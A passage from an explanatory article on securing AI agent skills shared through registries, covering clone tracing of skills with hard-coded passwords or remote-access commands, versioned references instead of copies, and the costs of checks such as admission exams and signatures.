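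Researchers started with 938 skills that contained security-relevant code, such as passwords written into the file or commands that give someone remote control of a computer. Their program linked these to 6,376 related skills by 2,301 authors. A registry that removed only the one skill found to be faulty could miss many related skills under other names.

However, only 16% of the 16,587 links led to a relative with the same kind of code as the starting skill. For example, one skill for testing the security of Linux systems had 22 relatives, and 8 of them had the code. The links show where to look for the error, but someone still has to check each skill.

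Zhu and colleagues also suggest that registries show users the best version in each group of similar skills. They measured completeness by length, number of code blocks and amount of explanatory text. These measures would be a risky guide to correctness, because if one owner had deleted a false command and another had kept it, the version with the error would look more complete.

### References in place of copies

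Seddik recommends that platforms distribute skills as versioned references instead of copies, which would make much of this searching unnecessary. A project would store a short entry such as this invented one, and the agent software would fetch the skill:

```
release-notes: example-owner/skills, version 1.4.0
```

If the author corrected the skill in version 1.4.1, an update bot could propose the new version to projects that still listed 1.4.0, as Dependabot does for packages.

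A project's reference to a skill should name an exact version. If it pointed to the latest version, corrections would reach every project automatically and at once, but so would new mistakes and new commands. With an exact version, someone has to approve each change, and many people won't, just as many don't update their software packages. Nobody has yet compared skills installed by reference with copied ones.

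References also make adaptation harder. Teams that adapt a skill to their project would need to keep their changes separate so that updates don't erase them. A reference stops working if the owner deletes the source, unless a registry keeps the old versions.

### What the measures cost and who would pay

| Measure | Main cost | Who would bear it |
|---|---|---|
| Format check | Almost no computing, but time to fix minor defects | Authors |
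| Existence check | Repeated lookups and review of false alarms | Registries for packages, adopters for their own files |
| Test or admission exam | Agent runs, and work to write tasks with reliable answers | Registries for the runs, authors or registries for the tasks |
| Signature | Care of the signing key, a new signature for each release, and a check at installation | Publishers and adopters |
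| Review of popular sources | Skilled readers, again and again | Code-hosting platforms, registries or security teams |
| Clone tracing | One ordinary computer, plus a check of each match | Registries, then the owners of the copies |
| Versioned references | A system to fetch and update skills, and review of each update | Makers of agents and registries, then adopters |

Exams vary the most in how much money and time they take. The math exam with Haiku covered five skills and cost Chettupalli and Dingari $1.29 in model fees. But each run answered a single question, while the runs in NVIDIA's test with one available skill averaged more than four minutes. The number of runs also grows quickly. A registry that tested 100 skills in four agent programs, with four tasks per skill and three attempts at each, would need 9,600 runs, because every attempt is made both with and without the skill.

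Most of the money would go toward testing skills that are then rejected. Chettupalli and Dingari simulated a library in which 94% of the candidates had no effect, as in SWE-Skills-Bench. With the correction for testing many skills, the registry needed 23,702 runs for each helpful skill it admitted. Those runs would cost roughly $30 to $70 at the prices in the math exam, and could cost many times more for long programming tasks. Without the correction, the registry needed only 12,956 runs per helpful skill, but 35% of the skills it admitted were useless.

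A company such as NVIDIA has a reason to pay for tests of skills that teach agents to use its own products. The author of a free skill gets little in return for writing a hundred test tasks, and a free registry gets little for running them. Adopters get the benefit, but each saves only a little trouble.

People who copy folders by hand bypass the registry, so the agent's maker may be best placed to run the quick checks. When the agent software first finds a new skill in a project, it could look up the packages and files the skill names and warn the user about any that don't exist. Everyone who adopts the skill would then get the check, however they obtained it.
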